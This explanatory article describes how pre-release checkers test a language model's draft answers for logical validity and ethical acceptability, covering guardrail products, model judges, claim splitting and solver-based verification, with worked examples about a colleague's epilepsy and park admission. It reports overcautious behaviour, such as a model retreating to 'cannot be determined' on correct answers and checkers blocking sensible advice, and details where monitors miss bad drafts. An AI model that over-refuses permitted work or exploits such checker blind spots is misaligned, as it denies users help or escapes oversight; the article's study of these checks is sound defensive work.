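# Checking the logic and ethics of a language model's answer before it is released

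## What the check examines and where it sits

A pre-release check is a stage in an AI system that examines a language model's answer before the user can read it. A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Companies run such checks to catch abuse, leaked personal data or invented quotations. A check on logic and ethics tests whether the answer's conclusions follow from the reasons it gives and whether the answer is ethically acceptable.

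### From question to release

When a user sends a question, a model called the generator writes a draft answer. Before the user receives it, a separate stage called the checker examines the draft and returns a verdict. The checker may be another language model, a logic program, or the two working together.

In the sequence that AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sets out for its customers, a draft that passes the check goes to the user. A draft that fails usually goes back for rewriting, with the checker's findings attached, and is then checked again. If the problem is ambiguity or missing information, the system asks the user to clarify. The server in *ABDA-NL* (2026), a research tool for exploring arguments about a scenario, compares every citation and quotation in a draft with the source documents. It returns a failing draft to the model only once, and if the second attempt also fails,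 the user gets a short notice instead of an answer.

Checking an answer before release makes users wait longer. Chat services often display text as the model produces it, but a check on a whole argument needs the full answer, because the conclusion may come in the last sentence. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the company's logic checker accepts only complete responses, and the delay grows with the complexity of the rules.

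### A worked example

Suppose a user asks what to do about a colleague who has epilepsy, and the generator writes this draft:

> People with epilepsy can have seizures at work. Your colleague has epilepsy. So he will have a seizure at work, and you must report him to the manager.

The draft changes "can" to "will" and infers a duty to report from two statements of fact alone. A user who follows its advice would give a man's private health information to his manager. Yet the draft contains no abuse, and a fact-checker would find nothing wrong with its first two sentences, since both are true according to the user.

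### Other places to intervene

A developer could try to prevent such a draft through training, which adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. In *Position*, Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024) distinguish training from guardrails, their term for algorithms that take a model's inputs or outputs and decide whether and how to act on them to reduce risk. Training makes bad drafts less likely across all conversations, but it doesn't check the particular draft about to be released. It also requires access to the weights, which a company renting someone else's model often doesn't have, while a checker needs only the text.

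The two approaches combine easily. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how the company trains its models to respond safely and then adds layers to catch unsafe inputs and outputs. In some launches, safety reasoning in these layers took as much as 16% of total computing power.

Screening the user's question happens even earlier, before the generator has written anything. It can reject a request for help with a crime, but it can't catch the faults in the epilepsy draft, because the question was ordinary and the faults first appeared in the answer.

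Some checks run after release. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has its Claude models assess each conversation right after responding. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. This helps a company find people who misuse its model, but it doesn't help the user with the epileptic colleague, who has already received the bad advice.

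### Valid, true and cogent

Logicians use "valid" more narrowly than most people do. An argument is valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises (the reasons it offers) are true. A valid argument can still have a false premise and a false conclusion, as in "All fish can fly; a trout is a fish; so a trout can fly."

An argument can be invalid even when every statement in it is true. For example, in "Some mammals live in the sea; whales are mammals; so whales live in the sea," all three statements are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. If whales are replaced with horses, the premises are still true but the conclusion is false. A checker that only looked up each statement in an encyclopedia would miss this error.

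Most everyday reasoning is not valid and does not need to be. For example, someone might argue that the next bus will probably be late because the last forty buses on the route were late and the timetable hasn't changed. The next bus could still be on time, but the argument is cogent because its premises are acceptable and relevant to the conclusion, and they support it well enough without guaranteeing it.

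How much a checker rejects depends heavily on the standard it applies. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024) applied a strict one in *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement*. They had GPT-3.5-turbo, a model now several generations old, explain why various everyday acts are wrong. An explanation counted as valid only if its facts (E), together with the statement describing the act (s), logically entailed the violation (v) of a moral principle the model had named, written E ∪ {s} ⊨ v. When the model used only step-by-step reasoning, 22.9% of its explanations passed on the easier of two sets of statements and 10.3% on the harder.

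Those figures make the model look worse at reasoning than it probably was. An argument can fail a strict test merely because it has a missing premise, an assumption it needs to be valid but doesn't state. A logic program can't get from "I crushed the frog" to a breach of the principle against physically harming animals unless it is also told that a frog is an animal and that crushing does physical harm. A human reader supplies both facts without noticing. Quan and colleagues therefore sorted the failures into explanations that a plausible extra premise would repair and explanations with no discernible argument. A checker for ordinary prose needs a similar distinction, or it will block a lot of sensible advice for leaving out obvious premises.

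### Two senses of "ethically acceptable"

In one common sense, an answer is ethically acceptable if it complies with a policy, a written set of rules. The model gpt-oss-safeguard uses this sense. It takes a policy and a text, and returns a judgement on how the policy applies to the text, along with its reasoning. The developer chooses the policy, which need not have much to do with ethics. OpenAI gives the example of a video-game forum that wants to pick out posts about cheating. With a written policy, people who disagree about a verdict can at least argue about the same sentence.

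In the other sense, an answer is acceptable if its moral judgement is sound, meaning that it takes account of what matters in the situation, gives each consideration sensible weight, and reaches a defensible conclusion. There is no rulebook for this, and competent people may reach different conclusions. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning in language models, is meant to measure this kind of soundness. It pairs 1,000 dilemmas with 23,018 criteria from 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy. The criteria concern an answer's reasoning more than its conclusion. To check this, experts wrote high-quality reasoning for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas. The average scores for the two sides were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that chance could easily explain.

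An answer can pass under either of the two senses and fail under the other. A policy that covers only threats, hate speech and self-harm would not stop the epilepsy draft, which most people would still think poor moral advice. A policy that bans all medical advice might stop an answer that explains how to keep someone safe during a seizure, even though most people would want the user to have it.

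### Two ways to be wrong

A false approval occurs when the checker releases a draft it should have stopped, such as the epilepsy draft. A false rejection occurs when it stops a draft it should have released, such as one that suggested asking the colleague in private what he would like people to do if he had a seizure. A false rejection mostly hurts the user, who can complain or ask again, but a false approval in this case hurts the colleague, who isn't in the conversation and may never learn why his manager knows about his epilepsy.

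A checker can easily avoid false rejections by approving every answer, or false approvals by rejecting every answer. Similarly, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) note in *Constitutional AI* that an assistant that answered every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but completely useless.

For the same reason a single accuracy figure tells a developer rather little. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, trained a small language model to sort descriptions of actions into acceptable and unsafe, as a filter on what a robot arm may do. It was right about 73% of the time. Taking "positive" to mean unsafe, as their discussion implies, the breakdown looks like this:

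| | Model judged it acceptable | Model judged it unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable (1,497) | 1,173 | 324 false rejections |
| Unsafe (1,285) | 419 false approvals | 866 |

The model let through about a third of the unsafe descriptions and stopped a little over a fifth of the acceptable ones. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut call their system a conservative safety filter, which is hard to reconcile with those counts. However, the full system has an adjustable risk threshold, and a stricter setting would approve fewer unsafe descriptions but reject more acceptable ones.

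Counting either kind of error requires agreement on what the checker should have done. If one person judges the checker by compliance with a policy and another by sound moral judgement, they will count different errors in the same set of verdicts.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of checking the ethics of a machine's output before releasing it is older than chatbots. In *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009) put a component between a simulated armed drone's controller and its weapons. The component suppressed any attack that violated the encoded laws of war. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot with 23 rules and a classifier that estimated whether an answer broke them. The system scored eight candidate answers,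 partly on those estimates, and showed the user the highest-scoring one. In Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model criticise its own drafts against written principles and revise them, but they used the revised drafts as training data instead of showing them to users.

None of these exactly matches the check described above. Sparrow's classifier ranked answers but could not withhold them, so if all eight candidates were bad, the user still got the least bad one.

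All three have successors, including several lines in robotics. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) traces one line from Ronald Arkin's governor to "consequence engines", which simulate the outcome of an action before permitting it. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) keeps explicit rules but allows exceptions. Its care robot shows a resting patient the next exercise after a minute. If the exercises cause the patient physical problems, it instead suspends the session and alerts a nurse. Other work writes the rules in ordinary language. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) reports that automatic amendments to one robot constitution raised its score on a safety benchmark from 68.7% to 80.6%. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes robots that reason about safety before acting and also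 have low-level systems such as collision avoidance.

Sparrow's classifier read the text of a rule together with the conversation, but it had learned the task from people's ratings of whether Sparrow had broken its own rules. Models like gpt-oss-safeguard take whatever policy a developer writes, and the developer can change it without retraining the model. They have not replaced classifiers trained for one policy, which OpenAI concedes can still do better when trained on tens of thousands of good examples. For training against written principles, OpenAI now teaches its main reasoning models the safety policies directly and has them reason about those policies, a method it calls deliberative alignment. The cycle of criticism and revision now also runs at the moment of release, as in the AWS sequence.

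### A stage built from separate parts

No standard product or test seems to check both logic and ethics and return a single verdict, so developers who want a combined check have to assemble it themselves.

The closest commercial product is Amazon Bedrock Guardrails. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists six safeguards: filters for harmful content, forbidden topics, particular words and sensitive personal information, a check of answers against source documents, and a check against logical rules. The content and topic filters can block an answer outright, while the logic check only reports findings and leaves the decision to the developer's software. AWS advises using them together. The logic check compares claims with rules from a document the customer has uploaded, so it is narrower than a test of validity in the logician's sense, and a result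 of "valid" covers only what those rules capture. In AWS's example, a student's claim to be allowed to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note could pass if the rules have no way to record that a note is fake. Guardrails AI's *Logic Check*, a plug-in from 2024, looks for logical fallacies in a model's output and tries to correct them, but it has no ethical component.

Tests of models come closer to combining the questions of logic and ethics, but they score them separately. *MoReBench* has one group of criteria for "Logical Process" and another for "Harmless Outcome", where "logical" means explaining how the moral considerations interact, which is different from formal validity. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) measures logical quality alongside value alignment, but value alignment there means fit with the individual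 user's priorities, so an answer that suits a selfish user could score well. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), a reply to *MoReBench*, does combine the two standards, describing moral competence partly as organising considerations into "a logically valid and normatively reasonable answer". That is a description of what a model should be able to do, and nobody has yet turned it into a check that an answer must pass before release.

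The epilepsy draft shows how separate checks can all miss a problem. Amazon's content filter covers hate, insults, sexual material, violence, misconduct and attempts to manipulate the model, and the draft doesn't fit any of these categories well. The personal information filter looks for details such as addresses and dates of birth. The draft contains neither, although it tells the user to pass on private information. The logic check would help if the customer had uploaded a workplace policy with a rule about disclosing a colleague's health. Without such a rule, the system would probably release the draft.

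## What the checker is shown and how it breaks an answer into claims

A developer building a checker must decide how separate to keep it from the generator and how much of the conversation to show it. The checker must split the draft into individual claims before it can test whether one follows from another.

### Degrees of separation

The checker is least independent when the generator criticises its own draft within the same reply. A developer can make it more independent by starting a fresh conversation with the same model and passing on only the draft, or by giving the draft to a different model. A logic program is more independent still, because it isn't a language model.

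In *Trustworthy AI Through Dual-Role Reasoning*, Li-Chen, Lobo-Santos and colleagues tested the closest arrangement on six models from 2024 and 2025. In a single instruction, they told the model to write a tentative answer as a helpful assistant, then examine it as a critical evaluator and give a final answer. In three versions of the instruction, the evaluator worked from legal theory (precedent, standards of evidence), ethical theory (duties, consequences, virtues, rights) or psychological theory (cognitive biases, overconfidence). In a fourth version, used for comparison, they asked only for simple reflection.

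Ethical critique raised every model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions, by between 0.2 and 4.2 percentage points. On BBQ, which tests whether a model answers from evidence or from stereotypes, its effect ranged from −0.8 to +2.8 points. Psychological critique had the most uneven effect. It raised the accuracy of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, by 6.1 points on TruthfulQA and lowered it by 6.1 on BBQ. On BBQ, the model corrected 59 wrong answers but changed 126 right answers to wrong ones, nearly always by switching to "cannot be determined".

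One of these retreats shows how a logical check can be too strict. The text described two neighbours, one unemployed and one an engineer at a large tech company, and the question was which of them worked as a developer. The model picked the engineer, then objected that not every engineer is a developer and withdrew its answer. The objection is correct if the standard is validity, but BBQ counts the cogent answer as correct, so the model lost the point.

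The paper's example of a successful correction replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The question was which US president was the most recent never to have been *Time*'s Person of the Year, and the model first answered Gerald Ford. Its critique included a false claim that Ford was chosen in 1974, and the model changed its answer to Donald Trump. *Time* chose Trump in 2016 and never chose Ford.

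Critique helped more with harmful requests. Of the replies that kept to the required format, between 9% and 28% still complied after ethical critique, depending on the model, compared with 26% to 52% after simple reflection. But all 480 requests were harmful, so the test couldn't measure how many acceptable answers the same critique would have blocked. The drafts also depended on which instruction the model was given. Before any critique, the drafts of one model, DeepSeek-V3, complied 73% of the time under the ethical instruction and 32% under the simple one.

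Moving the review to a fresh conversation removes one known bias. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write code and rate whether it was correct. When the model saw the code in a fresh conversation, it rated code that passed its tests above code that failed in 99% of comparisons. This fell to 92% when it rated its own previous message and 89% when it wrote and rated the code in one reply. Merely telling the model that it had written the code made little difference. The bias shrank or vanished when the code came from someone else, so a developer who tests a self-check on examples the model didn't write may miss it.

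*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) found a smaller benefit from reviewing in a fresh session. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Song scored the reviews with F1, a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of complaints that were right. Fresh-session reviews scored 28.6% and single reviews in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that chance could explain. A second review in the original session scored clearly lower, at 21.7%. The benefit may have been smaller partly because the errors were planted in separate sessions, so the model wasn't reviewing its own mistakes.

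Different models find partly different errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 57% of the planted errors, while two reviews by Claude found 43%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from mixing models. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work. Outside reviewers also raised some false alarms, mostly by reporting that real features or tools did not exist. Models from different developers still share some errors.

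A logic program gives the same verdict every time on the same input. In *ABDA-NL*, a program called ABDA determines which conclusions stand, and the language model may only report the results. One built-in scenario, a lawsuit over a baseball, has 19 facts, 20 assumptions and 38 rules. Some rules hold necessarily and others only normally. For instance, a man who testifies that he controlled the ball normally did control it, unless his testimony was inconsistent.

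However, ABDA can't process prose, so a language model has to translate new statements into ABDA's notation. Two runs may translate the same sentence differently, so ABDA-NL shows each translation to the user for approval. A pre-release check can't easily do the same, because the user hasn't yet seen the answer.

### The draft alone, or the question too

A checker needs to see the question as well as the draft to test a reply such as "Yes, that dose is fine," which doesn't name a drug, an amount or a patient.

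But seeing the question can mislead the checker. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied what they showed a model judge, a general language model instructed to assess another text. When the judge saw short factual answers together with the questions, it flagged 54% of the correct ones as wrong. With the answers alone it flagged 20%, and with the relevant background knowledge 15%. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the question led the judge to think of its own answer and mark down anything different. The instructions were also worded differently, so the question may not be the whole cause. In Song's experiment with different models, withholding the original request changed F1 by between −0.2 and +3.0 points, but Song did not test whether chance could explain those changes.

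Giving the checker source material makes a larger and more consistent difference. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that the answer wasn't in the passages it had retrieved. One passage did give a price per square foot. A judge shown only this careful-sounding reply found nothing wrong in three attempts, but it caught the error when it was also shown the passages. Using a better judge did not make up for missing sources. On 1,100 claims, all three judges tested did better with the source documents than any of them did without, although the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

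When a user asks for advice, the main source for the answer is often the user's own message. The epilepsy draft states that the colleague has epilepsy because the user said so. If the user had written "I think he may have epilepsy", the draft would have presented a suspicion as fact, and a checker that wasn't shown the message couldn't detect the error.

The ethical check needs even more context. In *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025), a model judge rated health and financial advice for a generic user and again for a user with a detailed profile. For highly vulnerable users, the typical score fell from 5 out of 7 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). Adding a few personal details to the question, so that the generator could take them into account, didn't fully close the gap.

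Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, found a similar pattern in 15,555 real health conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A judge rated each answer twice, first with the last five exchanges in view and then with a profile drawn from the same user's earlier conversations. About one in four conversations first rated safe were rated unsafe for that user the second time. Advice to fast, for example, carries little risk for a healthy adult but a serious risk for someone with an eating disorder. In both studies the judge was a language model and no clinicians validated its scores, so part of the drop in safety ratings may occur simply because mention of an illness makes the judge more likely to rate an answer unsafe.

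A checker may not use the context it is shown. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 models as judges of whether requests were safe. When a request contained slang or events too recent for the judges to know, a short explanation raised F1 by 0.06 on average. But the judges rarely changed a verdict when the context contradicted what they had learned in training.

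The logical check needs the user's messages only to complete replies that make no sense on their own and to supply facts the user provided. After that, whether a conclusion follows from its premises depends only on the claims themselves. A developer could have one model use the conversation to rewrite the draft as self-contained claims, then pass just those claims to the logical check, so the wording of the question can't influence the verdict.

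The ethical check would lose too much information that way. Whether to tell the manager about a colleague's epilepsy depends on what the colleague wants, whether he drives or works at heights, and who else already knows. The user's message may include some of these facts, but others may not be in the conversation at all.

### From prose to claims

Most tools for splitting prose into claims come from fact-checking. Applied to the epilepsy draft, such a tool should produce something like this:

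1. People with epilepsy can have seizures at work.
2. The user's colleague has epilepsy.
3. The user's colleague will have a seizure at work.
4. The user must report the colleague to the manager.

The draft's last sentence contained two claims, a prediction and a duty, that need separate verdicts. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that when a splitter doesn't divide a statement with several parts, the verifier tends to accept the whole statement on evidence for one part.

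The splitter has also replaced "he", "him" and "you" with the people they refer to, but "report him" is still ambiguous. It could mean telling the manager about the epilepsy now or reporting a seizure if one happens. A splitter should flag any ambiguity it can't resolve from the conversation. Claimify, a splitter introduced in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), does this.

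Next, the checker has to mark which claims are premises and which are conclusions. The word "so" shows that claim 3 is meant to follow from claims 1 and 2. The draft doesn't make clear whether claim 4 rests on claim 3 or directly on claims 1 and 2. If it rests on claim 3, it loses its support if claim 3 fails.

Fact-checking tools can discard words that this step needs. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) instructs the model to keep dates, quantities and negation when splitting text into claims, but to leave out hedges and discourse markers (linking words such as "so"). This does little harm in fact-checking, which tests each claim separately, but it would remove the argument that a logical check is meant to test.

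Losing a hedge can make the checker approve a bad inference or reject a reasonable draft. If a splitter shortens claim 1 to "People with epilepsy have seizures at work," claim 3 seems to follow, and the checker may approve the inference. If a better draft said "he might have a seizure at work" and the splitter dropped "might", the checker would reject the draft for a prediction it didn't make. The splitter should also keep conditions, because "tell the manager if he asks you to" is very different advice from "tell the manager".

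Finally, the checker sets aside text that asserts nothing, such as a greeting or an offer of more help. Here too, a fact-checking filter can remove too much. *DecMetrics* (2025) separates claims that evidence can support from material such as examples and hypotheticals. An encyclopedia can't confirm that the user must report the colleague, so such a filter might discard claim 4, the most important one for the ethical check. It might also discard an instruction such as "Tell your manager today", which isn't a statement but is advice that someone may follow.

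Recent tests suggest that the claims a model extracts from a text are usually faithful to it. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, 99% of the claims that Claimify extracted followed from the source text. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one misstated the answer, and 13 made no sense without the surrounding text.

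But 410 claims from 15 answers is about 27 per answer, so an average of almost one claim per answer couldn't stand alone. A fact-checker can skip that claim and lose only one verdict out of 27, but when claims build on each other, one unusable claim can leave everything after it unsupported. These figures also cover only the extraction of factual claims, which is probably easier than working out which claim supports which.

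### Missing premises

Claims 1 to 3 say nothing about duties, so claim 4 can't follow from them without a missing premise that does. Here are two candidates:

- **A:** Employees must tell the manager about any colleague who could have a seizure at work.
- **B:** Employees must tell the manager about a colleague's illness if it puts other people in danger, and should otherwise keep it private.

Many people would find either premise reasonable. With premise A, claim 4 follows from claims 1 and 2, provided that claim 1 is about everyone with epilepsy. With premise B, it doesn't follow, because the draft contains no claim that anyone is in danger. So claim 4 passes or fails the logical check depending on which premise the checker supplies.

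Claim 3 is different because no sensible premise would justify it. It would need the premise that whatever can happen to someone at work will happen. A checker can therefore reject the epilepsy draft without choosing between A and B, but it would have to choose if the draft had omitted the prediction.

If the checker could add any premise that would make an argument valid, every argument would pass, because it could always add "If these premises are true, this conclusion is true." A developer therefore has to limit what the checker may add, perhaps to general statements that most readers would already accept. This limit works well for statements like "a frog is an animal" but badly for rules about reporting colleagues, because readers disagree about them.

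A more cautious checker would include the premise in its verdict, saying that claim 4 follows if employees must report any colleague who could have a seizure. The ethical check could then examine that rule. Otherwise, the checker would add a moral rule to the draft and approve the result without anyone judging the rule.

### Quotations can be checked exactly

ABDA-NL compares quotations with their sources exactly, so this part of the check doesn't depend on a second model's interpretation. For each question, the server picks passages from the reference documents by matching words, takes at least one from each document, and records where each passage came from. The model must quote its sources word for word and name the file, and each quotation must appear in the passages the server gave it.

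A genuine line from another part of the same document would fail the test, because the model never received it. Before the service offers a model to users, the model must also pass repeated trials in which every quotation is exact and every reported verdict matches ABDA's.

A matching quotation shows only that the words are in the source. Suppose the epilepsy draft had correctly quoted a staff handbook: "Employees must report hazards to their manager." The server would confirm that the handbook contains the sentence, but the checker would still have to decide whether a colleague with epilepsy is a hazard.

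## Checking logic by translating the answer into formulas

After splitting a draft into claims, a checker can translate them into logical formulas. A solver, a program that decides whether a set of formulas can all be true together, then works out which claims follow from which. Researchers call the translation step formalization, and most of the difficulties arise there.

Two systems from 2023, Logic-LM and LINC, used a language model to translate a logic problem into formulas and a separate program to solve it. LINC used first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". Logic-LM could use several logical languages and let the model repair faulty translations. Both answered self-contained problems and did not check another model's prose.

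The results of Logic-LM and LINC depended heavily on the model used as the translator. *VERGE* (Singh, Cassel and colleagues, 2026) tested both on FOLIO, a set of short reasoning problems in English. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the translator, Logic-LM got 71.6% right and LINC 65.2%, while the same model reasoning in plain English got 70.4%. With a small open model from OpenAI, both did clearly worse than plain-English reasoning.

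Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, the logic component of Bedrock Guardrails, apply this idea to answers given to users. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes and tests the system. Of the 28 researchers, 27 work for AWS. AWS made the product generally available in August 2025 and promised "mathematically rigorous guarantees" (*Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, 2025).

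### From a policy document to rules

The system first translates a policy document, before any user asks a question. Bayless and colleagues illustrate this with an invented park's admission rules:

- Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season.
- Visitors over 65 get 40% off.
- Anyone who gets a discount pays a $10 processing fee.
- Visitors can pay up to half the fee in credits. A credit is worth $1 and costs 60 cents, and the park sells them in batches of five.
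- Using credits caps the discount at 25%.
- A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

A language model reads the document passage by passage and writes typed variables and rules. Each variable is a number, a true-or-false value or a choice from a list, and has a description in English. Here `isLowSeason` is true or false, and `admissionFeeAfterDiscount` is a number. One rule is "if `isLowSeason`, then `admissionFee` = 0.75 × `baseFee`". Another, 2 × `customerCredits` ≤ `admissionFeeAfterDiscount`, limits credits to half the fee. If a formula is malformed, the model gets the error message and tries again. The system then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing but come from different passages.

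Someone who knows the policy can check the result. The software flags variables that no rule uses and rules that contradict each other. It also displays each rule in simple English, using fixed templates so that a language model can't introduce mistakes at this step. The reviewer can try sample questions and answers or have the solver generate test cases. AWS also provides a "fidelity report", which scores how well the rules cover the document and links each rule to its source.

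Even a plain sentence can need interpretation. Bayless and colleagues gave the model judges in their experiments an example policy that grants parental leave to employees with at least a year of service. They told the judges that an answer granting leave after three months contradicts this policy. Strictly speaking, the two are consistent, because the policy as written doesn't cover employees with less than a year of service. Most readers would take it to mean "only after a year", but the solver will apply that restriction only if the translator includes it in the rule.

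### From an answer to a verdict

Language models translate the question and the draft answer into pairs of premises and conclusions, using only the policy's variables. For example, "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" becomes the premise `totalAdmissionFund` ≥ 50 and the conclusion `isEntryAllowed`.

The solver then tests each pair against the rules. Write M for the rules, P for the premises and C for the conclusion. The symbol ⊨ means that whenever everything on its left is true, what stands on its right must be true as well. There are four possible findings, and two tests are enough to tell them apart:

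| Finding | Condition | Can M, P and C all be true? | Can M, P and not-C all be true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | M ∧ P ⊨ C | Yes | No |
| Invalid | M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C | No | Yes |
| Satisfiable | Neither C nor ¬C follows | Yes | Yes |
| Impossible | M ⊨ ¬P | No | No |

"Valid" here means valid when the policy's rules are added as premises. Having $50 doesn't by itself entitle anyone to enter a park, so the missing premises come from M.

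The "Impossible" result prevents false approvals caused by contradictions. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so if the premises conflicted with the rules, the solver could prove any conclusion. An airline's refund policy produced such a conflict. One rule denied refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and another granted refunds to passengers whom the airline had denied boarding. A passenger turned away from a flight that then left fell under both. The system returned "Impossible" and listed the two rules, so a person could add the missing exception.

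Three more findings cover failed or uncertain translation. "NoTranslations" means the models couldn't express the text in the policy's variables, as when someone asks about the weather but the policy covers employee benefits. "TooComplex" means the text or its translation is too long to process. "TranslationAmbiguous" means the models translated the text differently from one another.

To detect such disagreement, three language models translate the same text independently. The confidence score of a premise-conclusion pair is the share of translations that imply it. If all three imply that the user can't enter, the score is 3/3. If one implies the opposite, the system lists both pairs, with scores of 2/3 and 1/3. The solver compares meanings, so two models can write the same condition differently and still agree. A translation that rules out the pair's premises doesn't count as support, because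 it would imply the pair trivially. By default, any pair that scores below 3/3 is "TranslationAmbiguous".

### A visit to the park

Suppose a user over 65 has $35.40 and asks whether that is enough to get in during the low season. The draft answer is "No, $35.40 is not enough."

| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the discount | $22.50 (40% off) | $28.125 (25% off) |
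| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Actual spending before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 ($9 for credits, $23.125 in cash) |
| With 10% tax | **$35.75** | **$35.3375** |

The user can get in with six cents left over, but only by buying exactly 15 credits. Ten credits would bring the total to about $37.54, and twenty would exceed half the fee.

Bayless and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 to judge the same answer to the same question, and both approved it. Both considered credits but dismissed them because credits reduce the discount, and neither worked out the total. The solver found the 15-credit route and returned "Satisfiable", with one scenario in which the user gets in and another, without credits, in which the user doesn't.

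The result depends on reading "final expense" as what the visitor actually spends. If the tax applied to the whole $38.125 fee, the total would be $35.94 and the draft would be right. The solver can't determine which reading the park intended.

### What "Can I visit?" asks

Under these rules the user has a way to get in, so the draft's "No" is false and "Invalid" would be the natural verdict. "Satisfiable" suggests instead that the draft might be right, depending on information it leaves out.

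The milder verdict comes from translating "Can I visit?" as the plain fact `isEntryAllowed`. That variable describes one visit, for which the user has bought some unstated number of credits. But the user wants to know whether any number of credits would get them in. If A(n) means that the user gets in after buying n credits, the draft's "No" translates to ¬∃n A(n), or "no number of credits gets the user in". This is false, because 15 credits are enough.

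The system instead tests whether entry is refused for every n, which would make the answer "Valid", or granted for every n, which would make it "Invalid". Neither is true, and the system in effect treats the number of credits as an unknown fact, such as whether it is the low season. "It depends" is a reasonable response to an unknown fact, but the user can choose how many credits to buy, so "can" only requires that some number of credits works.

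The system still refuses to approve this draft, but the mislabelling would also make the checker reject the correct answer, "Yes, you can visit." That answer would come out as "Satisfiable" because the user wouldn't get in without credits. The feedback could also lead a model rewriting the draft to say "No, not without credits," which is provable but leaves out the useful part.

Bayless and colleagues leave out quantifiers, the logical symbols for "every" and "there is", because policies written for people seldom need complicated ones. A developer could work around this by adding a variable for the lowest price available to the visitor. *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026) describes a rival system from IBM that does something similar. When an airline's rules don't specify which bag travels free, the program picks the option that costs the passenger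 least.

### How many answers it gets right

The main test used 522 question-answer pairs about policy documents, 349 correct and 173 incorrect. Bayless and colleagues made most of the incorrect pairs from correct ones, for instance by dropping a necessary condition or turning a "yes" into a "no". Nobody vetted the translated policies. The published counts total three times 522, presumably because each method was run three times.

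| Method | "Soundness" | Bad answers approved | Good answers approved | Share of approved answers that were bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations must agree | 99.2% | 2.5% | 15.6% | 7.4% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 98.6% | 4.2% | 31.7% | 6.2% |
| Three model judges who must agree | 98.3% | 5.0% | 29.0% | 7.9% |
| The same judges, given the translated rules instead of the document | 98.9% | 3.5% | 24.7% | 6.5% |
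| Logic-LM | 97.4% | 7.7% | 20.2% | 15.9% |
| RefChecker, a fact-checking tool | 84.4% | 47.2% | 87.6% | 21.1% |

The headline figure is the 99.2%. Bayless and colleagues describe soundness as the probability that content classified as valid really is valid, but they calculate something else:

soundness = 1 − (false approvals ÷ all cases)

The strictest setting made 13 false approvals in 1,566 cases, which gives the 99.2% figure. But it approved only 176 answers, so 7.4% of its approvals were false. A user who reads an approved answer would care about the 7.4%. The paper prints the formula and the counts, so a careful reader can calculate this percentage.

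Because the formula divides by all cases, a checker that approves nothing scores 100%. One that approves everything scores 66.9% on this test, which is the share of answers that were good. On a set with no bad answers, every checker would score 100%.

At its strictest setting, Amazon's system approved half as many bad answers as the three judges, but also about half as many good ones. A developer could get nearly the same result by rejecting at random half of the answers the judges approved, which would leave, on average, 13 false approvals and 152 correct ones, compared with 13 and 163 for Amazon's system.

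Requiring three translations to agree doesn't look worthwhile either. Compared with a single translation, it prevented 9 false approvals but also 169 correct ones. The single translation did slightly better than the judges in every column of the table, which is probably the best evidence for the method. But there were so few false approvals that chance could account for much of the difference.

The judges also approved fewer bad answers when they read the translated rules instead of the original document. They did this without a solver, so some of the benefit may come from stating the policy clearly.

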